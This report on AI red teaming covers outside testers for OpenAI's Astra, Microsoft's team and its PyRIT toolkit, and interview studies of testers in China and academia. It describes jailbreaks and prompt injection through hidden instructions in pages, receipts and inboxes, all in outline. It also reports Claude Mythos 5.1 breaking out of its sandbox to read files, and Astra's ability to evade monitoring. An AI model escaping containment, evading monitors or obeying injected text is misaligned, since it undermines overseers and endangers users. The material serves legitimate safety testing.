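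This kind of judgement becomes harder as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues warned in 2024 that testers would need more and more knowledge to assess answers correctly. On 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and Astra scored 55.8%. But experts still do better on some practical questions. When OpenAI asked Astra how to repair faulty versions of published laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, or 45% if refusals count as correct. OpenAI's benchmark for a strong expert, based on 19 scientists with doctorates, was 54%.

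Outside experts also contributed to the Astra assessment in other ways. Scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and devised three questions about each. Twelve others answered the questions to provide a human baseline. A survey of 14 experts helped OpenAI set provisional danger thresholds for new biology tests. The automated tests depend on this work, although much of it involved no attempt to make the model misbehave.

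### Outside testers in the 2026 system cards

The GPT-4 testers were individual experts, whereas the outside testers in the September 2026 card for Astra are mostly organisations. Four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. OpenAI gave them what it calls grey-box access, which let them see something an ordinary user would not, the stage at which the safeguards had blocked a message.

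None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to get past the company's policies and leave the model able to do the harmful task well, so lesser failures may have occurred. The firms also faced a system with several layers of defence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, so some attacks got past its refusals.

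OpenAI does not name the four firms in its account of their work, or give the number of testers or their hours. It does estimate that one part of the automated red teaming used 200,000 hours on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, or almost 23 years on a single chip. That figure covers only the target model's share of the computing. OpenAI's automated and internal searches did find new jailbreaks that drew out help with writing software exploits, and the company took steps against them. This does not show that programs outperformed people, because much of the internal testing could draw on the model's private reasoning and the company's unpublished safeguard rules, and the outside firms also used automated methods.

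OpenAI also used automated attackers to test Astra against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take control of an AI agent. Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks. A set of 1,810 attacks selected from contests run by the security company Gray Swan had an estimated success rate of 8.5% when the attacker had 15 tries at each scenario. The extra tries explain only part of the difference, since a 0.21% chance of success per try comes to about 3% over 15 independent tries. The outside attacks were probably harder to withstand, though the two sets also covered different situations.

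Outside testers can find less than the developer does. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws. The model solved 86 and its predecessor solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke into a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. The browser attack took 29 hours, and another 12 to adapt it to the official release, and the model could use up to 64 helper agents. The results don't contradict each other, because the targets and methods differed. But an outside tester's failure to find a danger is weak evidence of safety if the developer can test for longer or with more computing power.

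Anthropic also combines outside testers with automated tests. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, an outside partner reports that the model exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. To test agents against attacks, Anthropic has used external red teaming and a live bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find.

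In biology, higher test scores have made human judgement more important. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, points out that models keep reaching the top of the formal tests. The scores therefore no longer settle whether a model could help to create new kinds of biological or chemical weapon, so Anthropic also uses red teaming and uplift trials. The commentary calls the resulting assessments "largely vibe checks", which is harsh, but expert opinion is harder to reproduce than a test score.

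### Independence, time and secrecy

Ahmad and colleagues give independence as one reason for using outside testers, because it reduces real or apparent conflicts of interest. Yet OpenAI chooses and pays the testers, and decides what they may see and which of their findings matter. A tester who hopes to be invited back therefore has a reason to avoid being difficult. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* makes one employee responsible for both identifying new outside experts and assessing the quality of red-teaming reports.

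OpenAI can reply that it excludes people with conflicts of interest, looks for new perspectives in each campaign and publishes many of the findings. The Astra card does include unwelcome findings, such as one by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. This is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't publish only flattering results, but readers cannot know what else testers reported. Ahmad and colleagues themselves want people outside the company to set risk thresholds, and they want ways to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers find. Such rules would do more for independence than changing how testers are chosen, because the company would no longer be the only judge of what a finding means.

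Time also limits outside testing. The institute had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing it as an agent, so it made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall. For the private firms, OpenAI addresses this by bringing the same ones back for several launches, so that they already know its policies and safeguards. This saves time but makes the firms more dependent on the company.

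Even a thorough test goes out of date. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted how GPT-6.2 Astra refuses high-risk requests in November 2026, after finding that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks. The outside firms' good results in September were for a different model.

Confidentiality can be justified on security grounds. A new jailbreak is useful to criminals until the developer fixes it, and OpenAI withheld details of the software flaws that Astra discovered so that the makers could repair them. But security does not explain why a company would keep testers' hours or pay secret. In a 2024 workshop proposal, Zhang and colleagues, including OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, described red teaming as "often rendered opaque by non-disclosure agreements". *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* makes a case for publishing the instructions in particular,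 since they limit which harms an exercise can find. The developer could still remove anything dangerous before publication.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business over people OpenAI did not invite.

### Testing without an invitation

Anyone can test a released model as a customer, but safeguards may prevent them from reaching the model they meant to test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate that model in 2026, and that even professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting the new model or a weaker one. This can happen because, according to Anthropic's mid-2026 card, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when filters detect a cybersecurity request. The filters may be sensible protection for the public, but they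 could lead an outside tester to record the wrong model's abilities.

Uninvited testers also risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, because developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. They also asked companies to protect researchers from account bans, with universities or other independent bodies helping to decide who is a genuine researcher. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

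A criminal can claim to be a researcher, and the two may look identical during an attack. Independent vetting would help tell them apart. A promise not to sue is easier to defend, because the company can check afterwards whether the person reported the flaw responsibly, and it can still stop an attack in progress.

The proposal gained more support from researchers than from the government. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on circumventing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came mainly from the companies' terms and account controls, which an exemption would not change. Longpre and colleagues again called for legal protection in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, and proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, so that one report could reach every developer whose models share the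 flaw.

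## Microsoft's professional team: skills, training and toolkit

Microsoft's AI Red Team is a standing group of employees who attack the company's AI products before customers get them, whereas OpenAI's outside experts may work for the company only a few hours a year. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned in its first years of testing generative AI. Nearly all public information about the team comes from Microsoft, so it is better evidence of the team's methods than of their effectiveness.

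### From security specialists to a mixed team

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, whose job title is "Data Cowboy", formed the team in 2018. He began with cybersecurity experts, who mostly targeted older kinds of machine learning, such as image classifiers. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi led a separate group of Microsoft researchers who studied whether generative AI could harm people even without a security breach. The two groups decided they would be stronger together, according to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a feature Microsoft published in 2024. The combined team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others.

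GPT-4 forced the team to change its methods as well. In *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, a 2025 SC Media column, Siva Kumar recalls getting access to the model in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The team's tools, procedures and catalogue of known failures stopped working, and it "had to start all over again". Security teams were used to attacks from skilled hackers and hostile governments, but now they also had to consider children who wanted to make a chatbot swear.

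The column describes an unusually varied workforce whose members speak 17 languages between them, with 95% speaking more than one. Some know about bioweapons or social psychology. The team includes Ivy League graduates, people who never finished college, military veterans and people who have been in prison. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, trained in cognitive neuroscience, not security, according to The AI Summit's *From Neuroscience to AI Security* (2025). None of these accounts gives the number of people in each profession, so the team could consist of security engineers and one specialist in each of the other fields.

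Microsoft's July 2026 announcement, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, states that many of the most serious failures require knowledge of a field, language or region that no single internal team can fully supply. The company gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and began building a network of specialists who can join its operations. The laboratories may spend the money on any safety research they choose, which gives them more freedom than a tester on a company's project normally has. A laboratory that hopes for another gift may still hesitate to embarrass Microsoft.

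### How an assignment runs

Microsoft requires its staff to document every AI feature and get approval from a central board, according to the notes for a Microsoft Innovation Podcast interview with Joris De Gruyter, an engineer on the team. Only some projects go to the red team. In 2022 the company declined to tell a reporter what share did, but it said the work typically took six weeks to three months, according to Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022).

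By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. The largest group of products was applications and features with AI inside them, and the rest included models, plug-ins and the assistants that Microsoft calls Copilots. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the team's software, puts the number of operations at more than 100, but that figure may be a count of products.

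The team plans each operation backwards, starting with the impact an attack could have. Bullwinkel and colleagues break an attack down into the system, the person using it, the methods that person tries, the weakness that lets the methods work and the final impact, which they recommend choosing first. For the online shop's chatbot in the earlier example, the impact might be that the shop pays out money it doesn't owe. The testers would then list the ways this could happen. A dishonest customer might talk the chatbot into a promise, or hide instructions in an uploaded receipt. Someone might also get into the order database through an ordinary software flaw, without using the chatbot. A tester who started from a favourite jailbreak would probably test only the first of these routes.

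The methods in this scheme need not be sophisticated. Much academic work is about computer-generated strings of odd characters meant to defeat a model's safety training. Siva Kumar's team searched forums where people trade jailbreaks, including Reddit, Discord and 4chan, and found people sharing ready-made role-play prompts but none of these strings. This is a reason to test the simple attacks first, but it is weak evidence about capable attackers, who would have no reason to post their methods on such forums.

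The red team passes the problems it finds to a separate measurement team, which works out how serious they are, and other groups then develop fixes. For a new model, this work repeats in what Microsoft calls a "break-fix" cycle. Before the company released its Phi-3 models, which anyone can download, the red team attacked them, the developers trained them further and the red team attacked again. Harmful replies became much less common in every category. Lopez Munoz and colleagues warn that the percentages of harmful replies are inflated, because the team wrote its prompts to provoke them. The improvement could be inflated too, because the developers were training against the failures that this team had found. A team with different habits might have seen a smaller drop.

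### The work that still needs people

Bullwinkel and colleagues use software heavily but do not want it to replace testers. They think people still have to decide which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems and recognise kinds of harm that nobody has yet named. They single out three abilities.

The first is subject knowledge. A judge model can usually recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but it is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or dangerous chemistry. This claim is now the most dated, as the virology scores of OpenAI's Astra show, although experts still did better on some practical questions.

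The second is cultural knowledge. A remark that is harmful in one country may be meaningless in another, and a test translated from English will miss insults that have no English equivalent. The third is emotional intelligence, the ability to judge how a reply would feel to the person receiving it. The team once tested how a chatbot responded to users in distress. Siva Kumar gives the example of someone whose pet has died. A reply to that person can be cruel even if it is accurate, polite and within every written rule.

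Two more cases show how varied the team's tasks can be. In one, testers asked an image generator for everyday scenes, such as a secretary with a boss, without mentioning anyone's sex. They then labelled the pictures by hand to see which sex the model had given each role. The bias appeared only across many pictures, and no attacker was involved. In the other, the team tested an application that used AI to process videos and found an outdated video component with a known type of security flaw, which could let a specially made file reach the company's internal systems. Finding the flaw took conventional security skill and hardly any knowledge of AI.

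Bullwinkel and colleagues drew these cases from experience and did not run an experiment comparing what a mixed team and a team of engineers each missed in the same product.

### PyRIT, part by part

The team's main toolkit is PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit). It began in 2022 as a collection of scripts for individual jobs, and Microsoft (2024) released it for free. The version that Lopez Munoz and colleagues describe has six parts.

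| Part | What it does | The tester's chore it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Connect to the system under test, send messages and try again if the connection fails | Writing new connection code for each product |
| Datasets | Store prompts, and templates with a gap for the request | Finding and retyping known prompts for every test |
| Converters | Translate a prompt, change its tone, encode it, or turn it into speech or a picture | Producing variations by hand |
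| Scorers | Judge replies with fixed rules, a trained classifier or a judge model | Reading every reply |
| Orchestrators | Combine the other parts into an attack, from a single message to a long conversation | Sending each message and thinking up the next |
| Memory | Saves the original prompt, the converted version and the reply | Copying out conversations for the report |

For the refund test, a tester might write 20 customer stories. Converters could produce five versions of each, including some in other languages, and an orchestrator could send every version ten times. That makes 1,000 messages, all stored with their replies. The tester would still have to invent the stories, decide that refund promises matter and define for the scorer what counts as a promise.

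A target can even be an email inbox or a web page, which lets a tester plant a hidden instruction and see whether an AI agent follows it. Memory is especially useful with converters that use a language model, since these may rewrite the same prompt differently each time. Without the record, a tester could carry out a successful attack and not know which version of the prompt had worked.

The scorer deserves the most suspicion. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated PyRIT on Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot over ten increasingly difficult levels. A second AI model played the attacker and solved the first four. But the scorer recorded a success in one printed conversation where the chatbot left a letter out of the password, and in another where it only listed the letters the password contained. A person could easily have worked out the missing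 letter, so the defence had failed in the first case, but the second is more doubtful. The scorer checked whether the reply seemed to contain a password, not whether the password would work, and a tester who didn't read the conversations would have missed both problems.

The team's testing of the Phi-3 models shows how it divides work between people and software. Over six weeks the testers prepared hundreds of prompts, some paired with pictures, and covered 15 kinds of harm. For the text models they imagined two attackers, one with little skill and one with some. PyRIT ran all the single-message tests. It also ran the less skilled attacker's longer conversations, with an AI model writing each message and a scorer checking each reply. The testers handled the more skilled attacker's long conversations themselves, including ones that start harmlessly and escalate step by step, although PyRIT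 could already automate that kind.

### "Hours instead of weeks"

In Microsoft's best-known example of PyRIT's benefit, the team picked a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts, sent them to a Copilot and scored the replies. Microsoft reported that this exercise took hours instead of weeks.

Microsoft's announcement describes no measurement behind the claim. It gives no number of hours or testers, and nobody seems to have done the same job by hand for comparison. The arithmetic is plausible. If a person needed two minutes to write, send and judge each prompt, 4,000 prompts would take 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. But a good tester working by hand would try only a few dozen prompts, notice which ones came close to succeeding and follow those up. Microsoft did not report the useful comparison, which is between the faults found in a week with PyRIT and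 in a week without it.

The saving also applies to only part of an assignment. The Phi-3 assignment took six weeks with PyRIT used at every stage, which is the low end of the range Microsoft gave in 2022, when the toolkit was just beginning. The products were different, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that the team used the software to test more and not simply to finish sooner. Microsoft describes PyRIT fairly modestly, as a tool that points to areas that look risky, which a security professional then explores.

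### garak, Promptfoo and the skills that toolkits demand

PyRIT has two well-known alternatives, garak and Promptfoo. garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, works more like a scanner. It runs large sets of ready-made probes against a model and uses detectors to check the replies for security flaws, bias or invented facts. Promptfoo runs tests that the user lists in a configuration file, which makes it easy to repeat them after every change to a product. Lopez Munoz and colleagues consider PyRIT better suited to long conversations and to models that handle pictures or sound, though they were comparing their own tool with a competitor. A team that wants a routine check before each update could reasonably start with Promptfoo and turn to PyRIT once it has someone who can design new attacks.

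All three tools require some technical skill. PyRIT users write Python code, garak users type commands and Promptfoo users edit structured text files. Choosing the test is harder than running it. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) point out that PyRIT users must know which attacks suit which target, how to set up the converters and how to combine them. When an attack fails, the user has to build another one. Dheekonda helped write PyRIT, so he knows its difficulties well, but his company now offers an AI agent that operates such tools from plain-language instructions, so it benefits if the tools look hard to use.

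A linguist who has found an insulting reply in Telugu may need an engineer to turn it into a repeatable test. A team can pair the two, but a tester working alone has to learn some programming or keep using the chat window.

### What employers ask for

Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards*, a job listing published in July 2026, offers $320,000 to $405,000 a year. For a 40-hour week, the lower figure comes to about $154 an hour, roughly ten times what the company's crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk were earning four years earlier.

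The person hired will attack Anthropic's whole range of products, not just its models. The work covers payment fraud, groups of fake accounts, misuse of product features, and AI agents. Anthropic wants people who can carry out a whole attack as a real criminal would, and build software that keeps testing afterwards. They must also work with the product and policy teams on improvements.

The minimum qualifications come mostly from computer security:

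- experience of authorised break-in testing, red teaming or application security
- practical skill with web security tools such as Burp Suite and Metasploit
- experience of jailbreaking models, and of looking for prompt injection in large systems of AI agents
- experience of building automated tests, including tests for language models
- a record of finding new kinds of attack and combining several weaknesses into one
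- public work, such as blog posts, published bug bounty reports or entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws
- clear writing and speaking

Experience in machine-learning security, an understanding of AI safety and a background in fighting fraud are preferred but not required. Anthropic asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. It doesn't mention any certificate, and it encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement.

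The request for public work puts some good testers at a disadvantage. Someone who spent years testing unreleased models under a non-disclosure agreement may have nothing to show, while an independent bug hunter can submit published reports.

An earlier Anthropic listing, *Staff Red Team Engineer, Safeguards*, describes the role in almost the same words, so this was not a one-off vacancy. But the role represents only the engineering end of the field, and OpenAI's advertisement for a biosafety specialist was for quite a different job. *O que faz um red teamer de IA?* (2026), a careers article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, notes that some positions require programming and security testing, while others put more weight on evaluating content and spotting unexpected behaviour. It also cautions against taking Anthropic's salary as typical.

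### Courses and certificates

People who want to enter the field can choose from a growing number of courses. Hack The Box, which trains security professionals, worked with Google to develop a series of AI red teaming lessons suited to people who already work in security. DeepLearning.AI, which teaches machine learning online, has a short course on red teaming applications built on language models. It is closer to an introduction for developers. Learn Prompting, another online school, offers a certificate for AI red teamers.

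Exame suggests that beginners read about jailbreaks and prompt injection, then try ambiguous or contradictory requests on a chatbot in controlled tests and watch what happens. The magazine adds that a career requires technical and security knowledge. In the same article, it advertises three times a four-lesson AI course that it runs with a business school, but the course is about using AI at work, not red teaming.

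People who practise on games such as Gandalf know at once whether they have the right password. Real assignments seldom give such immediate feedback. A player can become very good at extracting passwords without learning how to choose which risks to test, judge a doubtful reply or write a report that a developer can use.

The existence of courses does not show that training makes people better testers. Most testers in the Korean study by Kim and colleagues soon improved, but this is only weak evidence that training helps. All of them had the same short introduction, so the study cannot separate the effect of the teaching from that of practice.

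A proper trial would randomly assign beginners to a course or to the same number of hours of unguided practice. Both groups would then attack an unfamiliar system, and judges who did not know who had taken the course would assess the findings. Without such results, a certificate mainly shows that its holder finished the course or passed the exam. An employer who asks for examples of past work, as Anthropic does, gets more direct evidence of ability, but only from people who have already had the chance to do such work.

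### Which profession the work belongs to

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, want AI red teaming to become a branch of computer-security red teaming. They argue that an attacker takes the easiest way into a system, whether through the AI model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one of the two is not imitating a real adversary.

They also think the two communities have complementary weaknesses, based on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about security red teams. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but they all left out several steps that are standard in security work, such as agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand or scanning the system for weak points. These omissions are less serious than they look, because a researcher who attacks a model on a university computer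 has no owner to negotiate with. Papers may also be a poor guide to what a team like Microsoft's does.

Security teams settle those terms in a document called the rules of engagement, which sets out what the testers may attack, what they must leave alone, what legal protection they have and when they may publish. Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to adopt this practice, along with the security profession's system for passing flaw reports to everyone affected. They cite a flaw that let people extract a model's training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

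Some people object that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that adopting security practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field. They propose separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties. Sinha and colleagues accept that AI has peculiarities. For instance, many of its flaws have no known fix, whereas a small code change repairs most software bugs. But they reply that security professionals have dealt with unfixable flaws before, in computer processors and internet routing, and have learned to limit the damage. They recommend that the team consult psychologists, chemists or other specialists about harms outside the security profession's knowledge.

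Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want a broader red team that starts work much earlier. They see red teaming as a way of questioning assumptions, and think companies miss the point when they test something they have already built. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and give the red team questions to ask at each, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. For the refund chatbot, someone might point out that a web form would do the job and could not make promises. Lawyers, managers, ethicists and policy experts can ask such questions just as well as engineers can.

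This would catch mistakes that attacking the finished product could not undo, but it makes the definition very wide. A lawyer who questions a business plan and an engineer who breaks into a server would both be red teaming, and a company could claim to have done it after a few meetings. Feffer and colleagues saw some value in red teaming as a "big-tent idea", but they also showed how easily a loose term can hide superficial work.

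Both camps want tests of whole systems, better reporting of flaws and help from specialists in other fields. Majumdar and colleagues borrow from computer security too, although they admit that its methods may not carry over well to systems that behave unpredictably. The camps still disagree about whether the specialists from other fields should advise a security team or be full members of the red team, and whether the work includes problems that involve no attacker.

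Microsoft's cases support both sides. A security engineer was the right person to find the flaw in the video application, but would have had no special advantage in judging the pictures of secretaries or the replies to grieving users. The company's hiring is close to what Majumdar and colleagues recommend, but its timing differs, because the Phi-3 testers received models that the developers had already trained. Anthropic's listing, by contrast, requires security experience and treats AI safety as a bonus. That makes sense for someone who will attack accounts, payments and agents, but an organisation that hired only from that listing would have few people able to judge a chatbot's advice to someone in distress.

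## Red teamers inside organisations: two interview studies

Two groups of researchers asked testers what their work is like and what hinders it. For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it, most of them at technology companies. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, mainly academics, who build or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. In both studies, someone else had often decided what counted as harm before the tester wrote any prompts.

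### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren and colleagues recruited 17 interviewees, finding the first on LinkedIn, WeChat and similar networks and then asking them to suggest others. Five were in-house red teamers, three were engineers who also did red teaming, five were university researchers and two worked for firms that test other companies' systems. The other two were a product manager and an outside expert in crisis management. Fourteen were in their twenties and only two were women. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

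The researchers used two interviews to refine their questions. The remaining 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two people then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the 266 labels into broader themes. This method can uncover problems the researchers had not thought to ask about, but it cannot measure how common those problems are. People also tend to recommend people they know, and two of the interviewees, aged 19 and 20, may well have been colleagues, since both tested for racial and religious bias in teams of eight.

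### Unwelcome findings

In security exercises, the people who defend the system are the "blue team". Some interviewees did both red-team and blue-team work. One spent his days designing attacks, running them and writing up suggested improvements for other departments. Where the two teams were separate, managers did not always want the red team to succeed.

Eleven interviewees described testing that started after the software was built, and four described testing that started just before release. A serious finding at that stage can mean expensive rework and a late launch. One tester at an outsourcing firm recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

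Another outsourced tester worked on a weather-forecasting system. His team got it to invent reports of weather disasters, some with entertaining details, and the managers at first thought the reports might do well on social media. Later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The testers had also paused the weather sensors connected to the AI, and the defenders could not fix the weakness. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up described a milder conflict. Early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, and staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

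Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance, meaning that people in the organisation oppose or delay the changes a finding requires. They recommend involving red teamers from the start, when a design is still easy to change. This would help with faults like the one in the weather system, which lay in its basic structure. It would help less with faults that appear only in the finished model, and managers with deadlines can still ignore early warnings.

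These accounts come only from the testers. The weather company's managers might say that pausing sensors went beyond the agreed test. Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to adopt written rules of engagement from computer security. Such rules could prevent that kind of dispute, but they could not stop a boss from hinting at who should win.

### Doing enough to satisfy the regulator

The outside expert helped test a government chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, a tester checked an AI system that writes comments under users' posts. He and three colleagues split a keyword list between them and discussed only the words on it.

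A list like this is easy to divide up and check, but nobody on such a team has the job of looking for replies that insult a group or give dangerous advice without using a banned word.

An engineer at an online retailer said her company put shareholders first and assumed that regulators would not single it out for violations that were common in the industry. It would not be the least compliant company, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least". Ren and colleagues call this organisational mediocrity. The company finds harms and is willing to deal with some of them, but it stops once it has fixed enough to avoid punishment.

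China's official requirements cover more than a list of words, but they also set a pass mark. The national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 types of risk and requires at least 90% of a model's sampled replies to be free of all of them. A company that wanted only to pass would have little reason to keep testing once it reached 90%. The figure applies to the model's raw output, before any further filtering, so users might see fewer risky replies. The standard took effect in November 2025, the month *Organization Matters* appeared, so the interviewees had been working under earlier rules.

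One interviewee, who worked on an AI system for psychological therapy, described the opposite attitude. When a user helping to test the system showed signs of distress, his team offered to meet the person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The team saw this as a duty to people who were helping them.

### Attacks that the defenders expect

The third dynamic is organisational inertia, in which a red team finds little because its organisation discourages a thorough search. A university researcher explained that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model let that knowledge guide their search, and so attack where the defences are strongest. This risk is greatest when nobody on the team comes from outside. Inside knowledge is also useful, as OpenAI's internal testers showed when they worked with its unpublished safeguard rules.

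A manager can also narrow the search by asking for original attacks. The outside expert was told to use his imagination and avoid published attacks, because the engineers would already have blocked those. A red team could check that assumption quickly, especially with software that stores old prompts and resends them.

Specialists do not always make up for the lack of contact with users. The psychologists who advised the therapy project knew their questionnaires well, but users found the questions confusing or irritating when an AI system asked them, so the team had to shorten the questionnaires. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the testers gave vague answers, such as teenagers whose mental state might suffer, or "only consumers". One outsourcing firm brought users into its tests, but it chose aggressive ones and had them play attackers.

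### Junior teams, and sexual content passed to women

Ren and colleagues argue that organisations treat red teaming as marginal work and give it to people with little authority. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. On another, the red team was four part-time interns. An intern would understandably hesitate to tell a senior engineer that a product needs rebuilding.

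The general claim that red teams are small and outnumbered has less support. The interviewees' own teams ranged from four to 50 people, and the study does not give the size of each blue team. Students and recent graduates may also be over-represented because young testers recommended their friends.

The engineer at the online retailer said that men had originally done most of the testing involving AI-generated pornography. The man who introduced her to the job, who had resigned before she started, told her the images had affected his sex life, and a manager said the work could harm men's health. Managers reassigned the work from men to women until women did all of it. Ren and colleagues report that managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit. The team also felt more comfortable when a woman presented the material, which gave managers another reason to choose women.

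This account comes mainly from one woman at one company, who also made the remark about being second least compliant. It is good evidence that managers in at least one team assigned harmful work by sex, but it doesn't show how common this is. Most of the companies in the study offered testers no formal psychological support.

### Why testers did not rely on their tools

Of the 15 people in the main round of interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated red teaming but did not rely on the tools available to them. The 15 were not a random sample of testers in China, so the figure mainly shows that this attitude was common among these interviewees. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten.

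They said the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly or did not suit their needs. The social media tester said that a person still needed to review some content, because recognising harm often takes an emotional understanding that software lacks. A university researcher said that tools that label harmful material could spare testers from looking at it, but that people must first label a great deal of it to train the tools.

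The tester whose boss wanted the blue team to win needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model, but his scripts could not collect enough good examples from the web. He had ChatGPT rewrite each example in several ways, and his colleagues adopted the method. By his account, the red team then began to lead in exercises that the blue team had dominated.

He had chosen the original material and knew what he wanted from it, so ChatGPT only had to produce more like it. The tools that other interviewees distrusted were often meant to judge whether something was harmful, which is harder to check. Another university researcher, who generated attacks with optimisation algorithms, also thought experts should write the first examples and principles for each field before anyone trained a tool on them.

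### How training shapes the idea of harm

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched two websites where researchers share data and code, identified 107 suitable people and invited 76, starting with those whose work was most downloaded or cited. Only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to take part, so the interviews provide much less information about companies than the interviews in China do. They considered watching people at work but decided against it because much red teaming is confidential and observation would not have shown why people made their choices. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and to keep the answers concrete, the researchers asked about specific collections and papers that the interviewees had published.

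The 20 interviewees who saw red teaming as a search judged their work by the attack success rate and the variety of their prompts, since a thousand prompts that differ by a word or two cover very little. The two from language processing, who started from fixed labels such as hate speech or self-contradiction, measured how accurately a system matched those labels. If both groups tested the online shop's chatbot, the first would look for new ways to get a refund promise, while the second would first need a clear definition of a refund promise and a set of labelled replies.

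A researcher's training also affects which problems seem worth working on. One interviewee with a background in machine learning had little enthusiasm for rewriting prompts because he thought it contributed little technically. If many researchers feel this way, simple rewordings that cause serious harm may get less attention than clever but much less harmful algorithms.

None of the 22 interviewees had worked with specialists from outside computer science on red teaming, though some had done so on other projects. Several knew they lacked the expertise to make some judgements. Two could not decide whether a model's output of the lyrics to an Ed Sheeran song infringed copyright. Another, working abroad, struggled to classify questions about cannabis because the law there differed from the law in his home country. One said that only a professional could tell whether instructions for making poison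 gas were accurate.

### Making and reusing collections of prompts

Ten of the interviewees reused existing collections, some because they had few alternatives when they began and others because they wanted to compare their results with earlier papers. Reuse makes such comparisons fairer, but it also carries over the original authors' idea of harm. One researcher used BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories, and found that many of its entries described the same harmful act in different words.

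People who reuse a collection of prompts still choose what to test. One concentrated on illegal acts because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a collection called HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Two papers that name the same collection may therefore describe different tests. Researchers who use automated filters also rely on the judgements built into those tools. One researcher used an OpenAI tool to pick out adversarial prompts, then kept only those whose replies a Meta model classified as harmful.

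Building a collection from scratch gives the researcher more control, but the choices are still personal. A scientist in Israel built a collection about social stigmas by reading papers and asking people for suggestions. His team kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people in the United States. He combined prompts written by people, which he found subtler, with prompts from a language model, which covered more topics.

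Four interviewees drew on conversations between people and chatbots. One, testing models in Spanish and Basque, set 22 categories of risk beforehand. Another collected online discussions among people trying to "tame" a chatbot, then sorted their actions into six types. Setting categories beforehand makes results easier to compare. Sorting afterwards can reveal unexpected harms, though it depends more on the researcher's interpretation.

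### The support that researchers wanted

Most of the researchers preferred human judgement but could not get enough of it. One had run contests that produced more than two million conversations, far too many for people to read. Interviewees usually relied on judge models instead, but wanted better ones. They complained that a judge model could score the same prompt differently at different times, that good judge models were expensive to run, and that researchers adopted them without first testing them on the task at hand.

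Scoring every reply several times would even out the random variation, at extra cost, but it would not correct a consistent mistake, such as flagging refusals for mentioning a bomb, as the evaluator in Wan and colleagues' study did. Testing a judge against human labels is therefore more important. Yet only eight of the 22 reported using human reviewers or inspecting results by hand, and most had no criteria for choosing the reviewers. One described his reviewers simply as well-educated people with good English.

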